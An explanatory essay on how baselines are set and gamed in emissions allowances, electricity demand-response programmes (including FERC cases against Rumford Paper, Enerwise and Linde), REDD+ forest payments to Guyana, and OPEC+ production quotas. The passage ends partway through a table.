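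The third requirement is proof of cause. A company may emit less because it closed a plant or moved production to a supplier, and total emissions may not have fallen. Rolfe gives the example of a factory that stops burning oil and buys electricity from a coal-fired power station. If the government protects the factory's old baseline and also counts the power station's higher emissions, it allocates allowances twice for the same activity. Rolfe would therefore subtract any increase in emissions elsewhere before adjusting a baseline. If a utility and its customer both contributed to a cut, they also need to show which of them owns it.

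How much a company must prove about the cause of its emission cuts depends on the remedy. For baseline protection, Rolfe required only that the company's action had really lowered its emissions, which engineers can estimate from the old and new equipment. He deliberately did not require additionality, meaning that the company would not have made the cut otherwise. Under that requirement, a company considering a slightly profitable cut might cancel it, because the cut would go unprotected and lower the company's baseline.

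He thought that to earn credit, a company should also have to show that it would not have made the cut without the reward. This depends on the company's motives, which are much harder to verify. No company can pass this test for cuts it made before anyone had offered a reward, so a government that credits those cuts has to justify the payment as fair treatment for companies that cut early.

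## Electricity customers paid to use less than their baseline

In demand response, a utility or grid operator pays customers to use less electricity during hours when power is scarce. It subtracts each customer's metered use from a baseline and pays for the difference. The milk and emissions schemes normally set a participant's baseline once, but demand response programmes commonly use a rolling baseline, recalculated for each event from the customer's last few weeks of use.

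An operator that pays a customer to use less electricity on a hot afternoon has to estimate how much the customer would otherwise have used, and the previous week's use is usually a better guide than the previous year's. But under a rolling baseline, a customer that cuts its use early loses credit for the cut within weeks, because the lower use becomes its new baseline.

### The highest five of ten days

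*Calculating Customer Baseline Load* (2015), a procedure from the New York utility Orange & Rockland, sets out a standard baseline formula from the state grid operator's manual. For a weekday event, the utility works backwards from two days before the event until it has ten weekdays, skipping holidays, earlier event days, the day before an event, and days of unusually low use. It then picks the five days on which the customer used the most electricity during the hours of the event, and averages them hour by hour.

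In the utility's example, the event runs from 11 am to 4 pm. On the ten earlier days, the customer used between 30 and 45 megawatt-hours (MWh) in those five hours. The baseline is the average of the five highest days, 42.8 MWh. The customer uses 15 MWh during the event, so the utility credits it with a reduction of 27.8 MWh.

The average over all ten days is only 38 MWh. If the customer ignored the event and used that average amount, it would still get credit for 4.8 MWh. A discussion of the formula published by NYISO, the New York grid operator, includes the complaint that picking the highest five days biases the baseline upward. The choice is easier to defend when events fall on hot days, because most customers use more than average on those days.

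Customers can also choose a same-day adjustment. The utility compares the customer's use between four and two hours before the event with the customer's use in the same hours of the five baseline days. In the example, the ratio is 3.5/3.7, or about 0.95, so the utility lowers the baseline by 5%. It caps the adjustment at 20% in either direction. According to *Demand Response Baselines*, a guide from the software vendor Energy Toolbase, caps of 20% to 40% are usual.

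### What happens to a permanent cut

Suppose a customer that has always used 100 units an hour permanently cuts its use to 80. Without the same-day adjustment, its baseline stays at 100 until more than five of the ten days in the window come from after the cut. Until then, the customer is paid for 20 units in every event hour without reducing its use any further. The sixth day of lower use brings the baseline down to 96, and each further day lowers it by another 4, until it reaches 80 after the tenth day and the customer is no longer paid for the cut.

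With the adjustment, the credit disappears on the first day. The customer's morning use is 80% of its earlier level, so the utility multiplies the baseline by 0.80, which lowers it to 80. A customer that cut to 70 would keep some credit, because the cap would hold its baseline at 80 until the older days left the window.

This treatment follows from what the operator is buying. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC)'s *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) quotes US rules that define demand response as a reduction from a customer's *expected* consumption. After a customer has spent two weeks at 80 units, the operator expects 80. The customer also needs a reward less than a dairy farmer does, because using less electricity lowers its bill, whereas producing less milk lowers the farmer's revenue.

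A customer that normally uses 100 units an hour and drops to 80 only during events gets paid each time, while one that always uses 80 gets nothing for the same use during the event. How much this discourages permanent cuts depends on how often events occur. Suppose the operator pays 50 cents a unit and calls events for 80 hours a year. Temporary cuts of 20 units an hour then earn $800. If power costs 15 cents a unit and the customer operates for 2,000 hours a year, a permanent cut of the same size saves $6,000, so the lost payments hardly matter. If events occur nearly every working day, the payments can easily exceed the saving.

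### Two paper mills in Maine

New England's grid operator, ISO New England, ran a programme of this kind from 2005. Participants offered reductions a day ahead for weekdays between 7 am and 6 pm, at a price of at least $50 per MWh. The operator calculated each new participant's baseline from that participant's first five business days, then updated it daily with a weighted average. It left out any day when it had accepted the participant's offer.

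Leaving those days out makes sense, because a customer's baseline would otherwise fall each time it did what the operator asked. But market prices were nearly always above the $50 minimum offer, so a participant that offered the minimum every day could keep its first baseline almost indefinitely.

Rumford Paper Company normally ran its 95-megawatt (MW) mill on power from its own generator. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), it turned the generator down by 30 to 40 MW during the five baseline days in July 2007 and bought the missing power from the grid, at a cost of about $120,000. It then returned to normal operation and claimed the fall in its grid purchases as a reduction every weekday for six months. The mill's consumption had never changed, but the baseline counted only power from the grid. Electricity consumers paid $3.3 million for the claimed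 reductions, of which Rumford received $2.8 million.

Lincoln Paper and Tissue did the same on a smaller scale. It cut a generator's output by 3 MW, which raised its grid purchases from about 16 MW to 19 MW and cost about $10,000. FERC found that the operator paid Lincoln $5,015 for its first day in the programme. By February 2008, Lincoln had received $379,016 and its baseline had fallen only from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW.

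Rumford admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied fraud. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and return its $2.8 million, but it was bankrupt, and FERC accepted $3.04 million in full settlement. Only $200,000 of that was a penalty. FERC also ordered Lincoln to pay a $5 million penalty and return its earnings. Lincoln agreed to the $5 million penalty in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), also without admitting or denying the allegations.

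FERC also pursued Competitive Energy Services, which had proposed Rumford's plan, and the consultancy's managing member, Richard Silkman. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013) gives the original penalties as $7.5 million for the firm and $1.25 million for Silkman. The firm told the Sun Journal, a Maine newspaper, that it had broken no rules and that the programme had a design flaw.

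The courts refused to end the case on these grounds. A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that the respondents had fair notice that FERC's rules prohibited such conduct, according to Troutman Energy Report's *U.S. District Court for Massachusetts Denies Motions to Dismiss* (2016). The U.S. District Court for the District of Maine later held that FERC had not sued too late, and in June 2019 it refused to let the consultancy and Silkman appeal that point early, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Federal District Court Denies Interlocutory Appeal Regarding the Statute of Limitations* (2019). The consultancy and Silkman settled in November 2020, before any appeal court had ruled. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* lists penalties of $708,159 for the consultancy and $600,000 for Silkman. The consultancy also returned $166,841.

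The firm was right about the design flaw, but that did not excuse the conduct. By January 2008, ISO New England was proposing to raise the minimum offer so that it would accept fewer offers and update baselines more often.

### Stadium lights and vented gas

Using a baseline from just before an event avoids the problem of old data, but customers who have notice can inflate it. FERC's June 2013 *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* concerns Enerwise, a company that enrolled customers with PJM, the grid operator for much of the Mid-Atlantic. One customer was the Maryland Stadium Authority, which owns the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore. Enerwise compared the stadium's electricity use during an event with its use in the two hours before.

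Stadium staff testified that Enerwise told them in 2009 to switch on everything they could before a demand-response event. On 24 September 2010, just after PJM announced an emergency starting in two hours, witnesses saw the stadium lights on, although there was no Orioles game that day. PJM noticed the irregular use, and neither Enerwise nor the stadium received any payment for 2010–11 based on that use.

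Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty and spend $500,000 on metering and control equipment, without admitting or denying a violation. It also returned $20,726 in profit from a separate problem, having promised 1.8 MW of reductions that the stadium's backup generators could not reliably deliver.

A more recent case, involving much more money, concerned a plant in Indiana where Linde distils oxygen, nitrogen and argon from the air, using up to 330 MW. MISO, the grid operator, calculated the plant's baseline from certain days in the previous 45, normally leaving out event days. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2024) describes how Linde worked out that seven days of high use would set its baseline for the next 38. Linde ran the plant hard for about a week, then offered reductions for about six weeks while following a lower production plan it had already made. From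 2020 it also ran equipment solely to raise its baseline, and vented the gases it produced.

Linde agreed to return $48.5 million and pay a $10.5 million penalty, and its utility returned $7.7 million. Like the other companies, it did not admit a violation.

Some customers can collect payments without inflating their baselines. FERC describes a steel mill that, from mid-2020, normally offered MISO a 100 MW reduction even when it had no reason to expect an outage. With a brief exception, MISO paid the mill whenever it accepted the offer and the mill's ordinary operations took its use below the baseline. If an operator pays for days below the baseline without charging for days above it, a mill can earn money even when its average use equals its baseline, much as a country can earn credits under annual accounting of emissions.

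### The Anaheim experiment

These enforcement cases document what particular companies did, but we can't use them to determine how common baseline inflation is. An experiment in Anaheim, California, helps measure how much a utility can overpay ordinary households. Wolak's *Residential Customer Response to Real-time Pricing* studied 123 households there from June to mid-October 2005. On days the utility declared critical, it paid one group rebates for using less electricity than a reference level during peak hours. A control group received no rebates.

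Households in the rebate group used 12% less electricity than the control group during peak hours on critical days. But the utility paid rebates for almost seven times as much electricity as Wolak estimated they had saved. Only about one in seven of the units it paid for was therefore a real reduction, compared with about half in the US milk diversion programme. Wolak concluded that the method for setting the baseline was far too generous.

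Much of the 12% also came from the rebate group using more than the control group on ordinary days and then coming down from that higher level. We would expect this if households were raising their reference levels, but it isn't proof, because the sample was small and the rebate group's use was not significantly higher on the days immediately before and after critical ones. If the rebates did lead households to use more on ordinary days, the net saving over the summer was even smaller than the estimate for critical days suggests.

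### Longer reference periods

A longer reference period makes inflating a baseline more expensive if the customer must keep its use high for the whole period. Rumford spent about $24,000 for each baseline day. A 30-day period would have raised its cost from $120,000 to $720,000, still far less than the $2.8 million it received. Linde needed only a week of high use under a 45-day rule because event days did not count toward the baseline. A longer period therefore helps little if a customer can fill most of it with event days.

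Using more days to calculate a baseline reduces the influence of one unusual afternoon, but it also brings in different weather and old production schedules, so the baseline may become more or less accurate. Critics quoted by NYISO thought even ten days matched the weather poorly, because fronts pass in a few days and seasons last for weeks.

A customer that cuts its use early keeps credit for the cut longer if its baseline is averaged over a longer period. If the baseline is a simple average of the last 60 weekdays, a customer that cuts from 100 to 80 has a baseline of 90 after 30 weekdays and 80 only after 60. Until then, the operator keeps paying for the old cut. Some operators deliberately prevent this. PJM's tariff (2018) requires baselines to represent actual load patterns and participants to report major changes in their operations, so PJM can stop crediting a permanent cut sooner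 than the averaging alone would.

### Control groups

An operator can randomly choose some customers not to ask to cut back and compare their use with everyone else's, instead of predicting each customer's use from its own past. If the households that weren't asked average 3.0 units during an event and those that were asked average 2.6, the average reduction is 0.4 units. Weather affects both groups equally, and one household can hardly change the result by inflating its own use.

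Such experiments also reveal errors in ordinary baselines. Todd, Cappers and colleagues, in *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods*, report that averaging a household's highest-use days and adjusting for weather performs best among the methods in use, but is still biased. One cause is spillover, in which a programme also changes what people do on ordinary days. For example, a household that gets used to running its air conditioner less lowers its own baseline. *Go for the Silver?* also attributes errors in non-experimental estimates to spillover, and to differences between households that join and those that don't. It points out that rebate programmes need an estimate for a particular household in a particular event, whereas a control group gives only an average.

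An early restrainer's payment therefore depends on how the operator divides the money. Suppose the operator uses the control group's average of 3.0 units as everyone's baseline. A household that had already cut its use to 2.0 units gets paid for a full unit without responding to the event, while a large household that cuts its use from 4.0 to 3.0 gets nothing. This method resembles benchmarking, and it rewards people for living in small flats as much as for restraint. If the operator instead divides the total payment equally, every called household gets credit for 0.4 units. The early restrainer is then paid the same as its neighbours, but no household has much reason to respond.

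Control groups are also unsuitable for a paper mill or an air separation plant, which may have no close equivalent. Synthetic control builds a substitute from a weighted mix of other customers, and *A Generalized Synthetic Control Method for Baseline Estimation in Demand Response Services* (2026) applies it to this problem. The method still needs enough customers whose use normally rises and falls with that of the customer being measured.

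US programmes now use group data mainly where individual data are missing. For households without meters that record use at short intervals, FERC (2026) says it let PJM replace fixed estimates of savings with representative samples of metered customers. A sample measures the group's use more accurately than a fixed estimate, but it is not a randomised control group, so PJM must still estimate how much electricity the households would have used without the demand-response event.

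Other programmes avoid part of the problem by setting a fixed level to which a customer must reduce its use. *Retail electricity costs and emissions incentives are misaligned* (2025) includes this option in its dataset of programme rules. If the level is 60 units, a customer that has already cut its use to 80 can reach it more easily than one at 100. The customer at 80 benefits from this if the operator pays a flat fee, but not if the operator pays for the difference between normal use and 60.

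### Buying the baseline in advance

The operator can also sell baselines instead of estimating them. Suppose customers can buy power in advance at 10 cents a unit and later sell back what they don't use at the market price. One customer buys 100 units, uses 80 when the price rises to 50 cents, and sells the other 20 for $10. Those 20 units cost it $2, so it makes $8. A customer that had already cut its use to 80 units, and buys only those, has nothing to sell, but it paid $2 less in advance. It could also have bought 100 units and sold the extra 20, but it would have lost money on them if the price had fallen below 10 cents.

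This remedy doesn't require knowing what either customer would otherwise have used. The customer that cut its use early keeps the full saving, and a higher baseline is no longer free. Of the remedies, this is the fairest to customers that cut early, provided that everyone can buy at the same price.

Customers who buy their baseline can still game it if they can predict that a separate buyer will pay more. *Mitigating Increase-Decrease Gaming with Alternative Connection Agreements* (2025) examines whether special grid connection contracts could prevent this in markets where grid operators pay firms to relieve overloaded lines by using more or less electricity than planned. The baseline is typically what a firm traded the day before, so a firm that expects an overload can buy 120 units, intend to use 100, and collect payment for giving up 20 it never needed.

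Contracts can also tie a customer's baseline to its past use. Under some real-time pricing programmes, a utility and a customer agree on a baseline in advance. NYISO reports that utilities needed one to four hours to prepare each baseline before reviewing it with the customer. If the utility sets the baseline from past use and charges its regular rate for that quantity, a customer with higher past use gets more protection from high hourly prices. A customer would therefore do better to cut its use after signing than before.

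## Forest payments to countries that had cleared little

A country that leaves its forest standing gives up possible income from timber, farmland and minerals, whereas a customer that permanently uses less electricity saves money on its bills. The usual forest payment offers the country little in return, because it rewards countries for clearing less than before.

These payments belong to REDD+, a framework that governments agreed under the UN climate convention. The letters stand for reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation, and the plus sign covers the conservation and better management of existing forest. In a results-based payment, a donor or a buyer of carbon credits pays a country after it has shown that its forest emissions were below a reference level. The reference level is the baseline, and it normally equals the country's average annual emissions from forest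 loss over a recent period. The Government of Guyana's *The Reference Level for Guyana's REDD+ Program* (2015) gives the general formula as

payment = (*H* − *E*) × *P*

where *H* is the historical average, *E* is emissions in the year in question and *P* is the price per tonne of carbon dioxide.

### Two countries with the same forest

Suppose two countries, Clearer and Keeper, each have 10 million hectares of forest. Clearer has been losing 1% of its forest a year, or 100,000 hectares, and Keeper 0.05%, or 5,000 hectares. Each cleared hectare releases 367 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and donors pay $5 a tonne, so a country earns $1,835 for each hectare of clearing it avoids.

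If Clearer halves its clearing, it earns $91.75 million a year. Keeper earns nothing if it continues to clear 5,000 hectares a year, and only $9.2 million a year if it stops altogether. If Keeper instead cleared 20,000 hectares a year until that became its average, it would then earn $27.5 million a year by returning to 5,000.

Paying only Clearer may also move some of the clearing to Keeper, as farming and logging companies look for land elsewhere. This is called leakage, and it was Norway's main reason for wanting to pay countries like Keeper. *Guyana*, by Norway's Ministry of the Environment, estimates that about 20% of the world's remaining tropical forest is in countries with high forest cover and very low deforestation.

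Strassburg and colleagues proposed a solution in 2009, which they called combined incentives. It replaces *H* in the formula with a weighted average:

payment = [*αH* + (1 − *α*)*G* − *E*] × *P*

Here *G* is what the country would emit if it lost forest carbon at the global average rate, and *α* is a weight between 0 and 1. If Clearer and Keeper were the only forest countries, the average rate would be 0.525%. With *α* at one half, Clearer's reference level would be 76,250 hectares and Keeper's 28,750.

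| Country | Past clearing (hectares) | Clearing this year (hectares) | Payment against own history | Payment with combined incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer | 100,000 | 50,000 | $91.75 million | $48.2 million |
| Keeper | 5,000 | 5,000 | $0 | $43.6 million |

The two reference levels still add up to the 105,000 hectares that the countries used to clear, so donors pay for 50,000 avoided hectares, which is how much clearing has fallen. Keeper gets almost half the money. But this works only if Clearer takes part, and Clearer would earn more under a scheme that used its own history. If Clearer stays out and changes nothing, donors pay Keeper $43.6 million even though neither country has reduced its clearing.

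### Norway's agreement with Guyana

Guyana has forest on about 85% of its land, and in November 2009 Norway agreed to pay it for keeping deforestation low. The *Joint Concept Note on REDD+ cooperation between Guyana and Norway* (2009) set a reference level of 0.45% a year, halfway between the two governments' estimates of deforestation in Guyana (0.3%) and in tropical forest countries as a group (0.6%). Its worked example assumed that Guyana would clear forest at its estimated historical rate, 0.3% of 15 million hectares. This would be 22,500 hectares less than the reference level allowed, and would earn Guyana $41,287,500 at the carbon value and price used above.

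The estimate was also much too high. Later measurements put Guyana's deforestation rate for 2000–09 at 0.03%. Kaieteur News (2011), a Guyanese newspaper, quoted a critic who said that Guyana could profit from expanding forestry while Norway paid it to reduce deforestation.

In 2011 the governments lowered the reference level to 0.275%, halfway between 0.03% and a new estimate of 0.52% for developing countries. They also added a cap. Norway would reduce the payment if Guyana cleared more than 0.056%, its 2010 rate, and pay nothing if it cleared 0.1%. The Guyanese government explained that, without a global system, the combined formula would have paid it large sums even if it cleared more forest. The cap was still fairly generous, since Stabroek News' *Stricter deforestation limits set in revised Norway deal* (2011) gives Guyana's average over the previous 20 years as 0.022%.

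In 2012 Guyana cleared 0.079% of its forest. With 18.4 million hectares of forest and the original carbon value and price, the payment before any deduction would be

(0.275% − 0.079%) × 18,400,000 × 367 × $5 ≈ $66 million

Stabroek News (2014) reports that Guyana lost 28.66% of the payment, or $18.8 million, for exceeding the cap. That left about $47 million, before smaller deductions for other forest damage. Guyana cleared forest that year at more than two and a half times its 2000–09 rate, so it would have earned nothing under the ordinary REDD+ formula.

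The cap gave Guyana a strong reason to limit further clearing. At a clearing rate of 0.056%, it would have earned about $74 million, so the roughly 4,200 extra hectares cost it around $6,300 each in lost payments. Without the cap, the formula would have reduced payments by $1,835 per extra hectare. The rate fell to 0.065% in 2014 and 0.048% in 2017, according to the *Ministry of Natural Resources release on Guyana*. It is hard to know how much the payments contributed to that decline, because mining accounted for more than 90% of the clearing between 2009 and 2012, and miners respond to much besides forest policy.

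By December 2016 Norway had paid about $150 million for low deforestation and better forest governance. The whole agreement was worth up to $250 million, according to Cato (2026) in *Jagdeo Urges World Leaders To Back Forest Protection With Financing*.

### The adjustment in the TREES standard

Guyana has since turned to the carbon market. Architecture for REDD+ Transactions (ART) is a programme that issues credits to governments, each representing one tonne of carbon dioxide. In August 2021 it added an option for "high forest, low deforestation" (HFLD) countries and regions to its standard, TREES. ART set out the rule in ICAO's *CORSIA Eligible Emissions Unit Programme Change Notification Form*, which it submitted to the UN's civil aviation agency. An applicant needs forest on more than half its land and a deforestation rate below 0.5% in every year of a five-year reference period. ART then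 gives it a score based on both figures, and it qualifies if the score is at least 0.5 each year. Its reference level is

*A* + (*S* × 0.05% × *C*)

where *A* is average annual emissions over the five years, *S* is the score and *C* is the carbon stored in its standing trees, measured in tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Other schemes have used larger adjustments. In a 2015 proposal to the UN for a combined national and global reference level, Guyana noted that a World Bank carbon fund allowed adjustments of up to 0.1% of the carbon stock. The proposal put Guyana's average emissions for 2001–12 at 9.4 million tonnes and its carbon stock at 19.1 billion. The table applies each rule to these figures and assumes a score of 0.9 for TREES.

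| Rule | Reference level (million tonnes a year) | Amount above past emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average | 9.4 | 0 |
| TREES adjustment | 18.0 | 8.6 |
| World Bank fund, largest adjustment | 28.5 | 19.1 |
| Combined national and global rates | 46.3 | 36.9 |

The last column shows what Guyana could claim each year if its emissions didn't change. The TREES adjustment is the smallest of the three but would still nearly double the reference level. ART holds back some credits as a buffer in case a country later loses the forest.

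Guyana's actual credits have been of a similar size. reddmonitor's *Crooked Carbon Business* reports that Guyana received 7.1 million credits for 2021 and 8.7 million for 2022, and the Government of Guyana announced 9.1 million for 2023. The American oil company Hess, later bought by Chevron, agreed in 2022 to buy at least $750 million of credits over ten years. Cato reports that Guyana expected more than $100 million from the programme in 2026, and that over 30 airlines had bought credits.

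### Whether the credits are additional

ART treats HFLD credits as automatically additional. Countries must submit a plan of the actions they are taking, but these may be existing policies. REDD-Monitor, a website critical of carbon markets, objects that Guyana can therefore earn credits without doing anything new.

The Environmental Defense Fund replies that protecting forest takes continuous work and that threats can emerge quickly, so a low historical average would underestimate the forest loss that would occur without payments. Teo and colleagues (2024) provide some support. They expected most high-forest, low-deforestation (HFLD) areas to lose more forest in 2020–38 than their historical baselines imply, and they considered adjusted reference levels very conservative for the areas at higher risk. But buyers purchase credits from particular countries, and countries whose forests face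 little danger can also claim the adjustment, which invites adverse selection.

On 30 April 2026, the board of the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market (ICVCM), which runs a quality label for carbon credits, ruled that the method did not yet meet its requirements but could after changes (*Observations in Relation to Category Assessment Jurisdictional REDD+*, 2026). The decision, *M49_ART_TREES_v2.0_HFLD_2026* (2026), would require each country to show that its earlier actions had significantly reduced emissions, that its historical average significantly underestimates future emissions, or both. An independent verifier would then have to confirm a threat of extra emissions about as large as the adjustment.

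Evidence about earlier actions would work much like baseline protection, since a country could show that its average clearing was low because it had already limited it. Evidence of future danger is more awkward, because a country that has permanently protected its forest may find it harder to prove a threat than one that has just approved a road or a mine.

ICVCM also found that TREES treats risk inconsistently. HFLD countries contribute less to the buffer because their emissions have been stable, but they receive the adjustment because their emissions are supposedly about to rise. ICVCM wants ART to remove the automatic buffer discount. It was less concerned that a country can keep its full adjustment while emissions run up to 15% above the five-year average. It thought that a persistent increase of that kind was unlikely and that a stricter threshold would be impractical because forest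 emissions fluctuate.

The adjustment is a percentage of a country's carbon stock, so overestimating the stock by 10% makes the adjustment 10% too large. ICVCM cited a UN assessment of Guyana as a sign that existing checks might not prevent overestimates, and it wants verifiers to compare every country's carbon figures with other credible sources. The UN assessment led Guyana to reduce its headline figures by more than half, according to Carbon Pulse's *Revised Guyana forest baselines show lower emissions, less removals after UN assessment* (2025). Those figures were for a separate submission to the UN, so the revision doesn't mean that half of Guyana's credits were false.

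The 58.4 million credits already issued are still eligible for CORSIA, the UN scheme under which airlines offset some of their emissions, according to EDF's *Integrity Council outlines path forward for CCP eligibility of ART TREES HFLD* (2026).

### Rewards and offsets

The case for paying countries like Guyana does not depend entirely on additionality. If only countries with a record of clearing can earn money, the others have a reason to start clearing. The Wildlife Conservation Society's *Statement on the Role of High Forest Low Density HFLD Credits* describes payments to countries that have cleared little as a hedge against leakage and a reward for Indigenous peoples' care of the forest. These countries can also complain that others are being paid to stop doing what they themselves never did.

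The complaint is weaker where the forest survived because nobody could reach it. ART acknowledges that distance from roads and settlements protected many of these forests until recently. A country with such forests resembles the firm whose emissions fell because it lost customers. But as roads and mines approach, leaving the forest alone becomes a sacrifice, so the country may deserve payment for future restraint even if it has little claim to payment for the past.

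Selling the result as an offset requires stronger evidence than a donor payment does because, as in emissions trading, an excess credit lets its buyer emit an extra tonne, whereas a donor that overpays only wastes money. EDF argues that HFLD credits should be interchangeable with other high-quality credits. That is hard to defend while the number of credits depends on a fixed percentage of carbon stock rather than on the danger to a particular forest. ICVCM heard complaints that oil companies with new concessions in HFLD areas had bought credits from the same areas. It replied that its rules cover how programmes generate credits, not who buys them.

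### Paying for standing forest

The Tropical Forest Forever Facility, which Brazil launched in November 2025, is designed to pay countries up to $4 a year for each hectare of standing tropical forest, without estimating what they would otherwise have cleared. According to the Mail & Guardian's *COP30 launches global forest finance facility amid indigenous rights concerns* (2025), satellites will monitor the forest, and the facility will reduce payments if forest is cleared or damaged by fire. At least 20% of the money must go to Indigenous peoples and local communities.

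At $4 a hectare, Clearer and Keeper would each start with $40 million. If, for illustration, the facility deducted $400 for every hectare cleared that year, Keeper would receive $38 million. Clearer would receive nothing at its old rate of clearing and $20 million if it halved that rate. Both countries would lose the same amount by clearing another hectare, and neither could gain from having cleared more in the past. Guyana could earn up to about $74 million a year before deductions, close to the minimum average of $75 million a year under its contract with Hess.

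Much of this money would go to forest that nobody was about to clear, so the facility may achieve less per dollar than a well-measured REDD+ payment. However, the money comes from investment returns, not offset sales, so overpaying a country doesn't permit anyone else to pollute. The facility also pays little to a country that cleared most of its forest long ago and now protects what remains, because that country has few hectares left.

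Under the plan, governments and philanthropies would provide $25 billion and private investors $100 billion. A fund would invest the money, pay the private investors their return and pay forest countries from the surplus. The consultancy Vista Analyse (2025), which assessed the plan for Rainforest Foundation Norway, expected this to yield $3 billion to $4 billion a year. If returns fall, the forest countries would lose money first, then the governments and philanthropies, and the private investors last. The economist Bård Harstad doubts that the fund can satisfy both investors and forest countries, according to UA.News' *Netherlands pledges $500 million for tropical forest conservation*.

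On 11 November 2026, pledges stood at $7.8 billion, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hope for World's Forests and Their Defenders at COP31* (2026). The facility's target for the end of the year was $10 billion. If private investors contributed in the planned proportion and returns were as expected, the facility could pay only about $1.10 to $1.45 a hectare across the 1.1 billion hectares it hopes to cover.

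Some of the pledges are also conditional. Carvalho and Sousa report in *Norway pledges $3B for forest fund, with conditions* that Norway offered to lend about $3 billion on condition that other donors provided at least $9.8 billion by 2026 and that its own share did not exceed 20% of the total. The facility planned to make its first payments in 2027, but Exame's *Filantropia promete US$ 88 milhões ao fundo brasileiro de florestas na COP31* (2026) reports that organisers had not yet set up the investment fund in Luxembourg or opened its bank account.

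## OPEC+ production baselines

OPEC+ consists of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) and allies including Russia. It doesn't pay its members to produce less oil, so each member gains from a cut only if the others also cut. If every member cuts output by 5% and the oil price rises by 10% as a result, each member's revenue rises by 4.5% (0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045). A member that ignores the agreement while the rest keep to it gains almost 10%, and one that cuts alone loses almost 5%. If every member pumped as much as it could, prices would fall sharply, according to Spokane Public Radio's *The United Arab Emirates is quitting OPEC oil cartel* (2026). Governments can openly agree to limit output, but companies that did the same could break competition law.

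### From baseline to target

OPEC+ gives each member a baseline, which it calls reference production, and subtracts an agreed cut to get the member's target. For 2019, most members' baselines were their output in October 2018, but Kuwait and Azerbaijan used September and Kazakhstan used November. Libya, Iran and Venezuela were exempt. Saudi Arabia's baseline was 10.633 million barrels a day (b/d), according to a table from OPEC (2019). After a cut of 322,000 b/d, its target was 10.311 million b/d.

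Some members have made further cuts that the group calls voluntary. They measure these cuts from their existing targets, not from their baselines or current output. In April 2023 such cuts came to 1.66 million b/d across nine countries, according to the oil newsletter MEES. A second set that November added 2.2 million b/d.

If a country's target is higher than its output, cutting the target may not remove any oil from the market. Figures from S&P Global (2023) imply that Angola's target that year was 1.46 million b/d, but its output in October was 1.15 million. Angola could have volunteered to cut its target by 300,000 b/d without reducing its output.

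The countries that made the 2.2 million b/d cut ended it in September 2025, a year early, according to Fakti's *OPEC+ freezes oil production quotas in December* (2026). In September 2026, they finished raising their targets to reverse the other cut. The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) reports that a separate cut of about 2 million b/d covers most members until the end of 2026.

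### The 2020 agreement

In April 2020, as the pandemic reduced demand for fuel, OPEC+ agreed to cut output by 9.7 million barrels per day (b/d) in May and June. The cut would shrink to 7.7 million b/d for the rest of the year and 5.8 million from January 2021 to April 2022. The group's statement, reprinted in ROGTEC Magazine's *The 10th (Extraordinary) OPEC and Non-OPEC Ministerial Meeting Concludes* (2020), kept October 2018 as the reference month but gave Saudi Arabia and Russia a baseline of 11 million b/d each. According to country figures in the Deccan Herald, almost every member initially had to cut 22.8% from its baseline, but Mexico cut less than 6%.

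With the older reference month, members that had kept to the 2019 cuts did not receive lower baselines as a result. Raising output in April 2020, when no limits were in force, also did not increase a member's baseline. Saudi Arabia raised its output by 1.55 million b/d that month.

By 2020, though, an October 2018 baseline suited some countries much better than others. The table uses output estimates from S&P Global (2020), in millions of barrels a day.

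| Country | Baseline | Output, March 2020 | Output, April 2020 | Target, May 2020 | Cut from March output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 11.00 | 10.15 | 11.70 | 8.49 | 16% |
| Iraq | 4.65 | 4.65 | 4.54 | 3.59 | 23% |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.17 | 3.45 | 3.84 | 2.45 | 29% |
| Kuwait | 2.81 | 2.90 | 3.15 | 2.17 | 25% |
| Angola | 1.53 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.18 | 16% |

Angola's output had fallen since October 2018, so it had already made part of its cut. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had increased its output, so it had to cut more to reach its target. Saudi Arabia's special baseline gave it a target about 280,000 b/d higher than its actual October 2018 output would have.

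The common baseline of 11 million b/d probably favoured both of the group's largest producers, though this is harder to judge for Russia. OPEC's 2019 table listed Russia's October 2018 output as 11.421 million b/d, above the baseline. The figures for Mexico and Oman for the same month also fell between the two agreements, by 13% and 11%, probably because the 2019 table included condensate, a very light oil that comes up with natural gas, and the 2020 baselines left it out. The International Energy Agency (IEA) later said that Russia had "never pumped anywhere close" to 11 million b/d.

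### The UAE's objection

In July 2021 almost every member supported a plan to raise output gradually and extend the agreement to the end of 2022. The UAE supported the increase but refused the extension unless the group revised the UAE's baseline. It had considered this baseline too low from the start but had been willing to tolerate it until April 2022, according to Reuters sources quoted by Zawya.

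The UAE's baseline was still 3.168 million b/d, although the country said it could produce nearly 4 million. Its state oil company was spending $122 billion between 2021 and 2025, partly to reach 5 million by 2030, according to S&P Global's *UAE supports OPEC+ easing cuts through Dec, but current baseline production 'unfair'* (2021). Argus' *UAE insists on Opec+ quota revision if deal extended* (2021) put the UAE's baseline at about 83% of its capacity, compared with 91% for Saudi Arabia and 106% for Russia. The UAE's energy minister, Suhail al-Mazrouei, called this "totally unfair".

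He wanted to use April 2020 instead, arguing that output in a month without limits was a better guide to capacity. The UAE's output also hit a record that month, so the change would have raised its baseline to about 3.85 million b/d. Other members feared that agreeing would lead to more claims, including from countries whose capacity nobody could fully verify.

On 18 July the group compromised, raising the UAE's baseline to 3.5 million b/d starting in May 2022, about half the increase the UAE wanted. But four other countries also got higher baselines, so the UAE's share of the total rose less than it would have if only its own baseline had gone up. The last column of the table shows the effect when the group's output is held at 5.8 million b/d below the old combined baseline and divided in proportion to baselines. The baselines, in millions of barrels a day, come from a table published by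 Connaissance des Énergies, a French energy website.

| Member | Old baseline | New baseline | Change in target at the same total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 3.168 | 3.500 | +179,000 b/d |
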